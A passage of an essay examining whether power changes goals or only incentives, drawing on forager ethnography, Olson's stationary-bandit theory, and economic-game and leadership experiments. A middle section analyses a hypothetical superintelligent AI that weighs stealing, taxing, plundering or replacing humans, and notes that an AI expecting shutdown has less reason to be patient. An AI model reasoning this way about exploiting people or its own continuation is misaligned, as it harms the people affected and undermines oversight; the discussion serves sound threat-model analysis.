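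Peter Freuchen, an anthropologist who married an Inuit woman, knew a colony of outcasts who had fled their bands after murdering someone or stealing a wife. One of them took another man's wife and taunted him about it, then took a second man's wife and forbade the husband to speak to her. One of the husbands and another man finally killed him. He had presumably grown up with the usual Inuit ideas about modesty, yet in the colony he did as he liked for a while. But a colony of outcasts probably has more than its share of aggressive men, as Boehm points out, so it's hard to tell how much the setting changed his behavior.

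A nomadic bully usually has little power, because he doesn't control the food supply and his followers can walk away. If the band stored food and he controlled the store, he could feed his supporters and let his opponents go hungry. A good salmon river would also help him, since a few men can guard it, unlike game scattered across a desert. If other groups occupy all the other good places, people who dislike him will find it harder to leave. If armed followers protect him while he sleeps, the Hadza method of getting rid of him no longer works. In the article excerpted by the P2P Foundation, Boehm says an entire community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

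Foragers with rich resources have often been unequal. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, review evidence from 34 regions and conclude that settled or unequal forager societies reliably emerge where food is dense, rich and predictable. The Kwakiutl of North America's northwest coast and the Calusa of Florida, for example, were hierarchical foragers.

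Stored food alone doesn't produce strong leaders. Many tribal farmers store surpluses and live in permanent villages, yet have no strong leaders and make decisions by consensus. The Yokuts of California, who were largely settled foragers, were somewhere in between. They had hereditary chiefs, but if a weak chief made unfair decisions or seemed too keen on his own advancement, people ignored him and turned to another. A leader may also find allies outside the group, which is perhaps why the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had been making his own deals with outsiders.

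Comparisons between whole societies are weak evidence that goals stayed the same. A Kwakiutl chief and a Hadza hunter had different upbringings as well as different opportunities. The man in Freuchen's colony is a better test in that respect, because he moved from one setting to another.

### Rival explanations of forager equality

Many anthropologists before Boehm thought equality followed from the way foragers live, without anyone having to enforce it. People who carry everything they own can't accumulate much wealth, and no one can easily build up authority when families keep moving between bands. This explanation keeps goals constant too, since it is about what a would-be dominant can do, not what he wants.

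Boehm accepts that such conditions help, but notes that tribal farmers are often just as egalitarian without them. It would also be strange for the Ju/'hoansi to work so hard at humbling hunters if nobody could become powerful anyway. I suspect the two explanations are more complementary than competing. A nomadic life keeps would-be dominants weak and makes it easy to leave them, so a united band is more likely to defeat them.

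Alternatively, people may share because they all gain from it. Suppose the best hunter in a band makes a kill on 40% of days and nine other men do so on 20% of days each. On his own, the best hunter would have no fresh meat on 60% of days. If all ten men share, the band goes without only when everyone fails, which happens on 0.6 × 0.8⁹, or about 8%, of days. Even the best hunter may prefer that, although he gives away more meat than he gets. This explanation also keeps goals constant, because a man who shares may have the same goals as one who hoards. But it explains sharing better than the lack of bosses, because a hunter could share his meat and still tell everyone what to do.

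Perhaps foragers instead raise their children not to want power. In that case, a Hadza hunter and a king behave differently because they have different goals, and the hunter might not change much if he gained a kingdom. The Utku expected restraint from one another. They kept Briggs at a distance for three months after she showed anger and tried to make a decision that belonged to the whole band. She could see Inuttiaq's effort to hold back strong feelings but saw no such effort in most of the other Utku, who may have hidden it better or had less to hide.

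Boehm asks why people with no inborn tendency to dominate would need all these sanctions. But a few would-be dominants in each generation would be enough to keep the sanctions in use, just as a town needs police even if most of its residents would never rob anyone. We can therefore infer from the sanctions that some people wanted to dominate, but not whether upbringing had weakened that wish in everyone else.

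*The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental evidence on whether foragers want equality for its own sake. Hadza participants played a game in which they could give to others or take from them, and they objected to inequality mainly when they had less than others. In PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes says that the Hadza do give away much of the food they get, but not because they are unusually generous. People secure equality for themselves by pressing others to share, and in the game "taking was key."

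This counts against the idea that a Hadza childhood produces a general love of equality. It is weaker evidence about the wish to dominate, because someone can want more for himself without wanting to order others around.

Finally, bands may have killed or driven out enough domineering men over the generations to make the tendency to dominate rarer. Boehm thought that long periods of egalitarian life could have changed human nature. In theory, even a small disadvantage would be enough. Suppose half of all men have an inherited tendency to dominate, always pass it to their sons, and leave 1% fewer sons than other men because some of them are executed. The ratio of domineering men to others then falls by 1% each generation. After 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years, fewer than one man in a hundred would have the tendency.

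In this explanation, goals change across generations, although each man may keep his own for life. The explanation is also weak because bands punish men for trying to dominate, not for wanting to. A man who wants to rule but prudently hides it will have about as many children as a man with no such wish. Natural selection may therefore have favored self-control and a good sense of when one can get away with something. If men who seized a rare opportunity also had more children, as Yudkowsky's evolutionary account assumes, the wish to dominate could have survived. In a later paper, Boehm assumes that humans are as inclined to hierarchy as the other African apes.

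### How equal the bands really were

Boehm followed Knauft in assuming that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki doubt this because recent foragers mostly live where farmers and industrial states didn't want to settle, whereas earlier foragers could also live along rich coasts and river valleys. Drawing partly on 27 archaeological sites from the Middle Stone Age, they argue that some people probably lived in large, settled or unequal groups as early as 120,000 years ago. Archaeologists can't observe whether such people had chiefs, so this is an inference from the food they ate and from how later foragers lived in similar places.

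If Singh and Glowacki are right, equality isn't the original human condition, and natural selection had less time and fewer places to breed out domineering men. Their view is still compatible with the idea that a united band can restrain would-be dominants, since that idea only requires that bands unite in some conditions and not in others.

Singh and Glowacki's argument about the Ju/'hoansi poses a bigger problem for Boehm. A report from 1928 describes hereditary leaders with considerable influence, but by the 1950s such leaders could not coerce anyone. In between, state-backed Tswana headmen had taken control of Ju/'hoansi territory, and many families had come to depend on Tswana and Herero herders. Later visitors may therefore have found weak leaders partly because outsiders had taken over much of what was worth controlling. The hunters Lee visited still insulted each other's meat, so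 the band's own pressure was real too, but we can't tell from his visits alone how much of the equality it produced.

*Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) argues that relative equality rests largely on people's concern for their own status, resources and autonomy. It lists several ways in which people maintain that equality, including demanding a share, leveling status, deciding by consensus and moving away. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, the review found some form of inequality in even the most egalitarian groups. This fits Boehm's thesis fairly well, because people can join forces against a bully because each of them hates taking orders, even if they don't value equality itself.

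Members of these bands may still be happy to give orders. Boehm notes that the equality he describes mainly holds among the heads of households, who are usually men, and that authority develops much more freely inside the family. Nobody in the band minded when Inuttiaq told his wife and younger male relatives what to do. Kankoat, an Ona man from Tierra del Fuego, told a visiting scientist who asked about chiefs that "the men are all captains and all the women are sailors."

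Bands varied a great deal in how far husbands dominated their wives, and foragers could turn on a pushy woman as well as a pushy man. But a man's being meek with his neighbors and bossy at home is consistent with fear of the neighbors keeping him meek. His upbringing could explain the difference just as well, if he learned as a boy that men give orders to their wives but not to their neighbors.

Meliou and Ramoglou object in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a reply to Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, that not everyone has the same access to the means of securing equality. Boehm saw an extreme case when he lived in a Serbian farming community in Herzegovina that had once been tribal. Women there moved to their husband's neighborhood when they married and lived among his brothers and cousins, so a young wife had few allies nearby to help her resist him. Women began to gain some authority only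 toward the end of their lives.

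## When more power makes conduct milder

The economist Mancur Olson observes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that captive hunter-gatherers produce too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. Farmers produce more, so armed men come to take the surplus. Men strong enough to stay and rule may treat the farmers better than men who can only raid them, even if both are equally greedy.

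### Bandits who settle down

Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. These warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This seemed odd at first, because Feng robbed people year after year, while the bandits soon left.

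A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves may go to the next gang. People who expect to lose what they produce soon produce very little. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, can get more by taking only part of the harvest, because his victims then have a reason to plant again. He also has a reason to stop people from killing or maiming his taxpayers. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thinks the usual comparison with a wolf is misleading.

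The stationary bandit may want exactly what he wanted as a raider. The only difference is that he is now strong enough to keep rivals away, so whatever he leaves with the farmers this year will help him collect more next year.

Suppose a territory would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and people work less as taxes rise, so that output is 100(1 − *t*) at tax rate *t*. The ruler then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*).

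| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 37.5% | 62.5 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

A ruler who wants only revenue sets the tax rate at 50%, which brings in the most. His subjects would be far better off without him, but they still keep more than a raider would leave them. He will also spend money on them if it pays. Since he collects half of any extra output, he will dig a ditch that costs 10 units if it raises output by more than 20.

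Another ruler also values what his subjects keep, at a fifth of the value he places on his own revenue. He therefore maximizes

100*t*(1 − *t*) + 0.2 × 100(1 − *t*)²

and picks 37.5%, which is worth 31.25 to him, compared with 30 at a rate of 50%. He gives up less than 2 units of revenue, and his subjects keep 14 more. He may do this because he is fond of them, or because he owns a fifth of the farms and gets a fifth of what is left after tax. An observer couldn't tell which from the tax rate.

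If he valued each dollar they keep at least half as much as a dollar of his own revenue, he would charge no tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority in a democracy will likewise redistribute nothing to itself if it earns a large enough share of the country's market income.

### Rulers who expect to be gone next year

A stationary bandit has a reason to hold back only if he expects to benefit later. Suppose the ruler who charges 50% could instead seize the whole harvest of 50 once his subjects have gathered it. In later years they would plant little, and he would get only 5 a year. He would gain 25 now but lose 20 in every later year. He is better off continuing to tax if a unit next year is worth at least 25/45, or about 0.56, of a unit now.

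Suppose a ruler values next year's revenue at 0.95 of this year's when he is sure of receiving it. If rivals have a 50% chance of overthrowing him each year, next year's revenue is worth only 0.475 to him, so he seizes the harvest. If he becomes strong enough to cut that risk to 10%, the revenue is worth about 0.86, and he goes back to taxing. His subjects are better off because his position is safer, although he cares no more about them than before. Olson thinks they have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king", and to want the king to have an heir he cares about.

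There is some evidence that autocrats protect property better when their hold on power is more secure. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, found a strong relationship between these rights and an autocrat's time in power. *Property rights in dictatorships* reports that monarchies protect property well compared with other dictatorships, and attributes this to their more predictable succession. But respecting property may help autocrats last longer, and monarchies differ from military regimes in many other ways.

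A case from the Democratic Republic of the Congo is more convincing because it follows the same armed group before and after it lost control of villages. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied villages that a rebel group, the FDLR, had been taxing. In 2009 the army drove the rebels out, but they survived in the nearby forest, and the army was too weak to protect everyone. For four to five years afterward, the rebels plundered the villages they used to tax. A targeted village's chance of suffering a kidnapping in a given year rose by 24 percentage points, and its chance of a rape rose by 18.

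Revenge doesn't seem to explain the attacks. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were stationed and used informants to find wealth. Other rebel groups in the east of the country showed no similar increase. One villager told the researchers that armed men who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save." Men in the forest were probably also poorer and more desperate than before, but that too is a change in their circumstances rather than their final goals.

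Armed groups in the region have also changed in the opposite direction. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that when demand rose for coltan, a mineral too bulky to hide, armed groups settled at the mines, where they collected taxes and provided protection. When demand rose for gold, which is easy to hide, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. People were better off when a militia or an army unit settled among them.

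Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of the argument treats a stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, though Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too. A ruler who wants to remake society may be willing to sacrifice the harvest, and others destroy it by mistake. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao genuinely wanted to help the poor, yet his Great Leap Forward inflicted enormous hardship on them. A stake in other people's output protects them only if the ruler cares enough about that output and understands what it depends on.

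### An AI with a stake in human output

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that far exceeds human abilities and gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

If a government can punish theft and would find it worthwhile, the AI buys what it wants instead of stealing it. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong for anyone to punish, but whose people can move to a rival AI's territory. If it is patient enough, it takes only as much as it can without driving them away. If people have nowhere to go, it faces the same choice as the ruler deciding whether to seize the harvest. It taxes them if it is patient, but if it is impatient it takes everything and gets less in later years.

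In the last version, the AI will deal with people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. People therefore mine only enough for themselves, and the AI has to pay them in advance if it wants more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan.

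The threat to stop mining works only if the AI can't force people to work. King Leopold II of Belgium, who personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, demanded quotas of rubber, and his police beat, maimed or killed people who failed to meet them. Thompson answers a similar worry by arguing that a patient slave-owner would feed, treat and even educate its slaves if this raised their output. Leopold had a stake in Congolese output, but the men who collected it for him had much less reason to care about future output. They earned commissions, and a soldier told a Danish missionary that their commissioner had promised them shorter service if they brought in plenty of severed hands. An AI that collected the output itself might avoid this problem, but it would still treat people well only where that raised output.

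A long lifespan doesn't guarantee patience either. An AI that expects its operators to shut it down next month, or a rival to defeat it, has little reason to be patient, much like the insecure ruler.

A bigger difficulty is that the AI may stop needing human output. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at mining zinc could gain by leaving the work to them, since its own computing power would have more valuable uses. This economic principle, called comparative advantage, shows that people could still produce something the AI wants, but not that their output would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

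Suppose people pay the AI 25 units a year in taxes. For a one-time cost of 200, it could replace them with robots that would bring it 60 a year. If the AI values a unit next year at 0.8 of a unit now, the people's taxes are worth 125 to it in total and the robots are worth 300 − 200 = 100, so it keeps the people. If it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, the taxes are worth 250 and the robots 600 − 200 = 400, so it replaces the people. So although patience makes the AI less likely to plunder people, it also makes it more willing to invest in replacing them.

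Thompson expects a self-sufficient AI to have little reason to steal. It might still harm people by accident, for example through pollution, and he suggests people could pay it to pollute less. It's unclear what they would pay with if they have nothing it wants. An AI that doesn't need people's labor could also still want their land. A greedy agent might therefore plunder people while it is weak, tax them carefully once it rules them, and push them aside when it no longer needs them, all in pursuit of the same goal.

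### When generosity becomes cheap

An agent that doesn't need other people may still care about them a little. Suppose it always divides its resources between itself and others in the proportion 100 to 1. It gives away about 1 unit when it has 100, and about 9,900 when it has a million. The agent hasn't become more generous, but the others may now have enough to live well.

An agent will divide things this way if it values each extra unit less the more the recipient already has. For example, it might value keeping *x* units and giving away *y* at 100 ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit for itself is then worth about 100/*x*, and one more for others about 1/*y*. The agent does best when these two values are equal, which happens when *x* is 100 times *y*.

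The argument fails if the millionth unit is worth as much to the agent as the first. Suppose it values keeping *x* units and giving away *y* at 100*x* + *y*. It cares about others, but each unit is worth 100 to it if kept and only 1 if given away, so it gives away nothing, whether it has 100 units or a million. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could be like this. At the other extreme, an agent that can use only 1,000 units and cares even slightly about others gives away nothing if it has 100 units, but 999,000 if it has a million.

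Human rulers are probably somewhere in between. One person can consume only so much, but Olson notes that autocrats' personal spending, even on palaces like Versailles, costs society less than their pursuit of military power, prestige and territory. A ruler who wants a bigger army than his neighbor's may never feel he has enough to spare.

Giving away a small share of its resources also doesn't stop an agent from taking what other people already have. Suppose others own 50,000 of the million units before the agent seizes control. It takes everything and then gives them 9,900. The agent is giving away far more than it did when it was poor, but the others have lost about four-fifths of what they owned.

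### Whether secure power improves people

A person who commanded an obedient, superintelligent AI might be more powerful than any ruler in history and have much less to fear. In August 2026, two contributors to an AI forum published a debate about how such a person would treat everyone else. One expected terrible outcomes, while the other thought good ones were likely. Both would prefer that nobody build an AI to obey one person.

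The pessimist argued that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler's power was more absolute. Leopold, for example, was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The early United States didn't need the labor of Native Americans, and that didn't save them, so a ruler whose superintelligent AI made forced labor unnecessary might still treat people badly. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone. If several such rulers competed, the pessimist expected the winners to be those who cared least about ordinary people.

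The optimist answered that no ruler in history has been secure. Kings who lost power often faced death or torture, and so did their families. Kings also wanted other people's land and labor, and they made terrible mistakes because their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. Someone with an obedient superintelligence would be safe, rich and well informed. The optimist argued that most people wish others more good than harm, so most would treat their subjects well if doing so took almost no sacrifice. He also expected secure power to make such a ruler a better person over time, by ending the competition for power that he thought makes people worse.

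The first of these claims could be true even if the second is false. The first is about incentives, and it is a version of the fixed-goal explanation, in which a ruler acts more mildly because he has less to fear and more to spare. The second is about character. If decades of safety made a ruler care more about other people for their own sake, his final goals would have changed, as they do in corruption, but for the better.

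Olson's theory and the example of the Congolese rebels suggest that people with a secure hold on others may treat them better, and Polybius thought that Agathocles grew mild once he felt safe. But a ruler who has nothing to fear from his subjects has less reason to please them. Bueno de Mesquita argues that autocrats are most likely to lose power in their first year or two, so they have an incentive to govern like democrats until their position is secure. After that, they can concentrate on rewarding the few supporters they need.

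Bueno de Mesquita explains Leopold's conduct in the same way. In Belgium, Leopold shared power with elected politicians and needed broad support. He backed public works to reduce unemployment and an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from working. In the Congo he needed only the support of his hired gunmen, and the regime may have killed as many as ten million people. Bueno de Mesquita doubts that racism alone explains the difference, because Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who also relied on few supporters, ruled brutally too. Leopold's prejudices could still have made him worse, since two rulers can be cruel for somewhat different reasons.

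The optimist can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligent AI could get without forcing anyone to collect it. That is a fair reply about labor, but it assumes that the new ruler's wants would be easy to satisfy without hurting anyone. It doesn't cover a ruler who wants obedience or a universe full of monuments to himself. If a ruler needs nothing from his subjects, how he treats them depends almost entirely on what he wants for them.

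The claim that character improves is more speculative. The optimist imagined a ruler who has centuries to reflect, can hear criticism without danger, and can always ask an honest AI whether his critics are right. People sometimes grow wiser in good circumstances, but they also grow complacent. One reader asked what would become of a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for and never faced a difficulty unless he requested one. The pessimist doubted that a ruler would accept an honest adviser, since rulers have always liked yes-men. Reflection may also only make a person's values more consistent, which would be disastrous if they were mostly cruel, though an improvement if they were mostly kind. The optimist accepted this last point and put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10%.

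He relied heavily on the lack of historical cases. If every known tyrant was insecure, their cruelty doesn't show what secure rulers would do. This weakens the evidence against his view but doesn't support the view itself, yet he put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%. He also called his uncertainty large, which is hard to reconcile with such a high estimate.

History can provide some evidence, because some rulers have been more secure than others. If security improves character, kings with no serious rivals should become kinder, even where kindness brings them no revenue or support. The studies of property rights don't test this, because even a greedy king has a reason to protect property if he expects to tax it for years. Stronger evidence would be a king who grew kinder during a long period of safety and stayed kind after a serious rival appeared.

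## Experiments and cases in which the same people hold more power

Economists can remove one person's power over another while changing almost nothing else. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the second player can't reject the proposal.

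Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled the results of many ultimatum experiments in 2004. The average offer was about 40% of the money, and responders turned down about 16% of offers. Christoph Engel did the same for dictator games in 2011 and found an average gift of about 28%, with more than a third of dictators giving nothing. These averages come from different people in different laboratories, but Forsythe and colleagues also found lower offers in the dictator game in 1994, when they randomly assigned players to the two games.

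Average offers therefore fall by about 12 percentage points when the other player loses her veto. Generosity and fear of rejection can each be enough to motivate the same offer, so people's offers in the ultimatum game don't divide into 28 points of generosity and 12 points of fear. Suppose a man who cares only about money has $10 to divide, and expects responders to accept a $2 offer half the time and a $4 offer 95% of the time. His expected payoff is 0.5 × $8 = $4 if he offers $2 and 0.95 × $6 = $5.70 if he offers $4, so he offers $4. A generous woman who thinks $4 is fair also offers $4. In the dictator game, she still gives $4 and he gives nothing.

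If 70% of people were like her and 30% like him, the averages would be exactly 40% and 28%, even though nobody's goals had changed. Real players vary much more, but the example shows why it is hard to tell who is generous from offers in the ultimatum game.

Fear of rejection doesn't fully explain how proposers behave, though. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues cite experiments in which proposers became more selfish as they gained power, but less selfish when the other player had no power at all. Perhaps people stop bargaining when the other person is helpless and feel responsible for them instead.

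### Dictators who can also take

Fewer dictators give money when they also have the power to take it, so the 28% average may not show that most people want strangers to have some of their money. In a 2007 experiment by John List, both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 to divide. About 71% of dictators gave something. When List also let dictators take up to $1 from the other player, only about 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, about 10% did.

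The dictators could still have given as much as before. If a dictator simply wanted the other player to end up with $6, being allowed to take a dollar shouldn't have changed her mind. It seems that many people gave because keeping everything was the meanest option, and they didn't want to be mean or look mean. Once there was a meaner option, they could keep everything and still feel decent.

The participants may have had the same goals in both versions, but if so, they cared about more than how much money each person ended up with. This makes the fixed-goal explanation harder to test. If researchers can assume another goal, such as not being the meanest, whenever the ones they first assumed don't fit, they can explain almost any behavior without concluding that people's goals changed.

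### Bosses and kings

In a dictator game, the dictator divides money that the experimenter provides, whereas rulers more often take what other people have produced or saved, and their subjects know it. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied this situation with students in groups of four. Each group played a single game, and nobody knew who else was in their group.

In one game, each player starts with $10 and can put some of it into a group fund. The experimenters triple the contributions and divide the fund equally. If *x*ᵢ is player *i*'s contribution, he earns

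10 − *x*ᵢ + ¾ × (the sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a dollar therefore gets back only 75 cents, but each of the other players also gets 75 cents. If nobody contributes, each player earns $10, and if everyone contributes everything, each earns $30.

The other game starts with $120 already in the fund, and players can take money out. The experimenters pay a player only $1 for every $3 he takes, then divide what remains equally among the players. A player who takes $3 gains 25 cents, because he receives $1 but loses his 75-cent share of the $3, and each of the others loses 75 cents. The incentives are the same as in the first game, but players begin with common instead of private property.

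Cox and colleagues ran both games with three distributions of power. In the first, all four players choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three did, but has the same limits as they do. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and can take as much of the fund as he likes.

A king gains no more from each dollar taken than any other player does. Selfish players in every role would take as much as the rules allow, and the rules let a king take more.

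The averages below are in dollars of the group fund, after tripling. For the game that starts with a full fund, each player's contribution is $30 minus what the player took. The last column is calculated from the averages. A group could earn between $40 and $120.

| Game | Each of the first three players | Last player | Group's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, private property | +16.44 | +10.62 | about $80 |
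| King, private property | +15.84 | −0.63 | about $71 |
| King, common property | +13.41 | −18.16 | about $55 |

The common-property kings took about $48 on average, while nobody else could take more than $30. Yet they earned only about $21.60, roughly the same as the private-property kings. Their subjects earned about $11, compared with $16 under the private-property kings. Everyone in the group, including the king, would have earned $30 if nobody had taken anything.

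The difference between bosses and kings doesn't require any change in goals, because a king who wants the others' contributions can take them, while the most harm a boss with the same wish can do is contribute nothing. Some of the damage came from the subjects, who contributed less, or left less in the fund, when there was a king than when all four players had equal power, presumably because they expected him to take money for himself.

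It is harder to explain why kings took so much more when the property was common, since both games offer the same payoffs. Cox and colleagues suggest that people are kind to those who have been kind to them. When players start with private property, anything they put into the fund is a gift to the king. When they start with a full fund, anything they take leaves less for him, so he may feel entitled to take something too. The same king could therefore take less in the first game than in the second because the other players had treated him differently.

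These results come from only 19 kings in each game. Cox and colleagues also doubled the number of king groups after they noticed the striking difference between the two games. They did this to check that it wasn't a fluke, but adding data after a look at the results makes the usual significance tests less trustworthy. When they allowed for what the first three players had done, only the common-property kings differed clearly from bosses. No student played both with and without a crown, so the comparison holds people's goals constant only on average, through random assignment. (Other researchers have since had language models play these games.)

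### Leaders who broke their own rule

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports an experiment that followed the same leaders as they gained power. The participants were business students in Switzerland who played for real money, and leaders earned about $59 on average.

Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which of three options a responsible leader should choose. The default gave the leader 100 points and a follower 70. An equal split gave them 90 each, and a selfish option gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. About 81% chose the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option. The researchers told everyone these results and then picked leaders, each of whom made 15 decisions.

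After five decisions, a randomly chosen group of leaders got two more followers. After ten, they also got a very selfish option that gave the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

The leaders who gained power had an estimated 20% chance of choosing selfishly in all of the first five rounds. This rose to 25% when they got more followers and to 39% when they also got the very selfish option. For the other leaders it stayed at about 14%. The first increase could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

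Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. In their model, a leader's payoff is

*L* + *lx* − λ(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how selfishly she acts, and *l* is what she earns for each unit of selfishness. The norm *n* is the most selfishness other people accept, and λ is how much it bothers her to exceed it. This discomfort is assumed to fall as her power *p* grows. If it does, she comes to care less about breaking the norm itself, which would be corruption in the sense used here.

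The experiment doesn't establish that λ falls, because more power also changed how much a selfish choice hurt each follower. The researchers kept the total harm the same by dividing it among the followers. A leader who took 50 extra points made a single follower lose 60, or each of three followers lose 20. Suppose a leader minds large losses disproportionately, so that a follower's loss of *d* points bothers her as much as losing *d*²/50 points herself. With one follower, taking the 50 points bothers her as much as losing 72, so she refuses. With three, it bothers her only as much as losing 24, so she accepts, even though her values haven't changed. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have thought they were doing less harm to each person, and agree that they were.

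The broken promises are also less damning than they look. The students had said what a responsible leader should do, and a person can believe that and still prefer the money. More than half of the leaders who never gained power also broke their own rule, but power changed how many people did so.

Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire started out less selfish, but the researchers found no sign that gaining power affected them less than others. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) found that power also increased a toxic form of narcissism in such people, and suspected that a growing sense of entitlement links power to its abuse. A leader who comes to feel entitled to more has changed, though perhaps only in what she believes she deserves.

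Bendahan and colleagues suggest keeping the terms of a leader's dealings with one follower exactly the same while giving her more followers and options elsewhere. If she then treated the first follower worse, neither new options with that follower nor smaller harms could explain it. This test would separate the explanations much more cleanly than their own experiment did.

### Moral reasoning away from the money

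Giurge and colleagues came fairly close to that test. They gave students in Europe a similar leadership task, with one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. They told the leaders how much power they had, then gave them three moral dilemmas before asking them to divide the money. One dilemma concerned a doctor considering an overdose of painkillers for a patient in pain. The leaders ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and the researchers scored how much weight the rankings gave to principles such as justice and the common good.

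Leaders with three followers scored six or seven points lower on the dilemmas than leaders with one, where the average score was 39 out of 100. The followers had nothing to do with the dilemmas, so new options and risks can't explain the difference. The difference is better evidence of a psychological change than anything in the payout decisions, although a person's reasoning about a hypothetical doctor may not reveal much about her final goals.

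The payouts themselves fit unchanged goals fairly well. Adding the very selfish option raised the share of leaders who chose either selfish option from 25% to 51%. The ordinary selfish option paid the leader an extra €2.50, and the very selfish one an extra €7.50. Some people presumably won't take money from others for €2.50 but will for €7.50, like the agent who set aside a scruple for a larger prize.

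Leaders with three followers were about as likely to choose selfishly as leaders with one (36% and 39%). In an earlier version with only one decision, Bendahan and colleagues had estimated that two extra followers raised the share choosing selfishly from 39% to 61% among leaders without the very selfish option. So one of the two effects disappeared when other researchers ran nearly the same experiment.

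Giurge and colleagues also suggest that having more followers makes leaders more selfish by making their reasoning less principled. I wouldn't put much weight on this explanation, because the evidence comes partly from exploratory analyses and weakens or disappears under some reasonable alternatives. Their scale of selfishness also ranks an equal split as more selfish than the default, even though the default pays the leader more.

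### Power as an amplifier

In all these experiments, researchers mainly compared averages. If power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish, the two changes can cancel out in the average, or the average can show only the change in the more common type.

In a set of experiments from 2001, researchers first sorted people by how they approach relationships. "Communal" people respond to what others need, while "exchange" people keep track of who owes what. In one experiment, each participant sat either in a professor's chair or in a visitor's chair across the desk, then chose some exercises from a list and left the rest for another participant. Communal people took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while exchange people took on less.

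Power seems to have revealed people's existing tendencies, considerate as well as selfish. People in the visitor's chair chose from the same list of exercises, so new options don't explain the difference.

Guinote and colleagues got similar results in a token game and a charity experiment, but they doubted that power strengthens character as such. In another of their experiments, 64 students imagined being either a managing director or an ordinary employee. Some then judged a man who had told a friend that the friend was quite smelly, which could seem rude or honest. The others judged a man who accepted party invitations even from people he disliked, which could seem outgoing or two-faced. The directors were more likely than the employees to see whichever trait they habitually noticed in people. But this difference disappeared when a word puzzle had first brought the other trait to mind.

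Guinote told the Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* that the environment "crucially triggers" whether powerful people act in character. Guinote and Chen (2018) develop this idea in *Power as Active Self*, arguing that people have several competing motives at any moment and that power makes them more likely to act on the strongest. A charitable woman who takes over a cutthroat firm might therefore become more ruthless than she was as a junior employee there, because running the firm keeps her attention on its goals.

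If that's right, power can change a person's conduct even when her final goals, options and risks stay the same, because it changes which of her goals get her attention. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, presents this as a departure from the old view that power simply removes obstacles to doing what one wants. The expected-value model can't explain this effect because an agent in that model weighs everything it values in every decision, which people plainly don't do.

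### Which results depend on priming

Much of this research relies on priming, which means exposing people to words, images or memories in the hope of influencing them without their noticing. The experiments on communal and exchange people use priming, since the chair in those experiments gives nobody real power, and so does the experiment with Donald and Robert. The ultimatum and dictator games and the experiments with kings or paid leaders don't use it.

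The token game relied partly on priming. Its finding that power made people act more in character doesn't depend on priming, since participants got their power through a say in a university decision. But the prompts were scrambled sentences, so priming is the basis for the claim that a prompt can override character. In the charity experiment, the prompt was a list of charities to choose from, which is a more ordinary kind of influence.

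Scrambled-sentence tasks have a poor replication record. The method goes back to a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer, in which people who had unscrambled hostile sentences judged a man who behaved ambiguously to be more hostile. In 2018, Randy McCarthy and colleagues reported on more than 20 laboratories that had repeated the experiment with over 7,000 participants. The sentences shifted the ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

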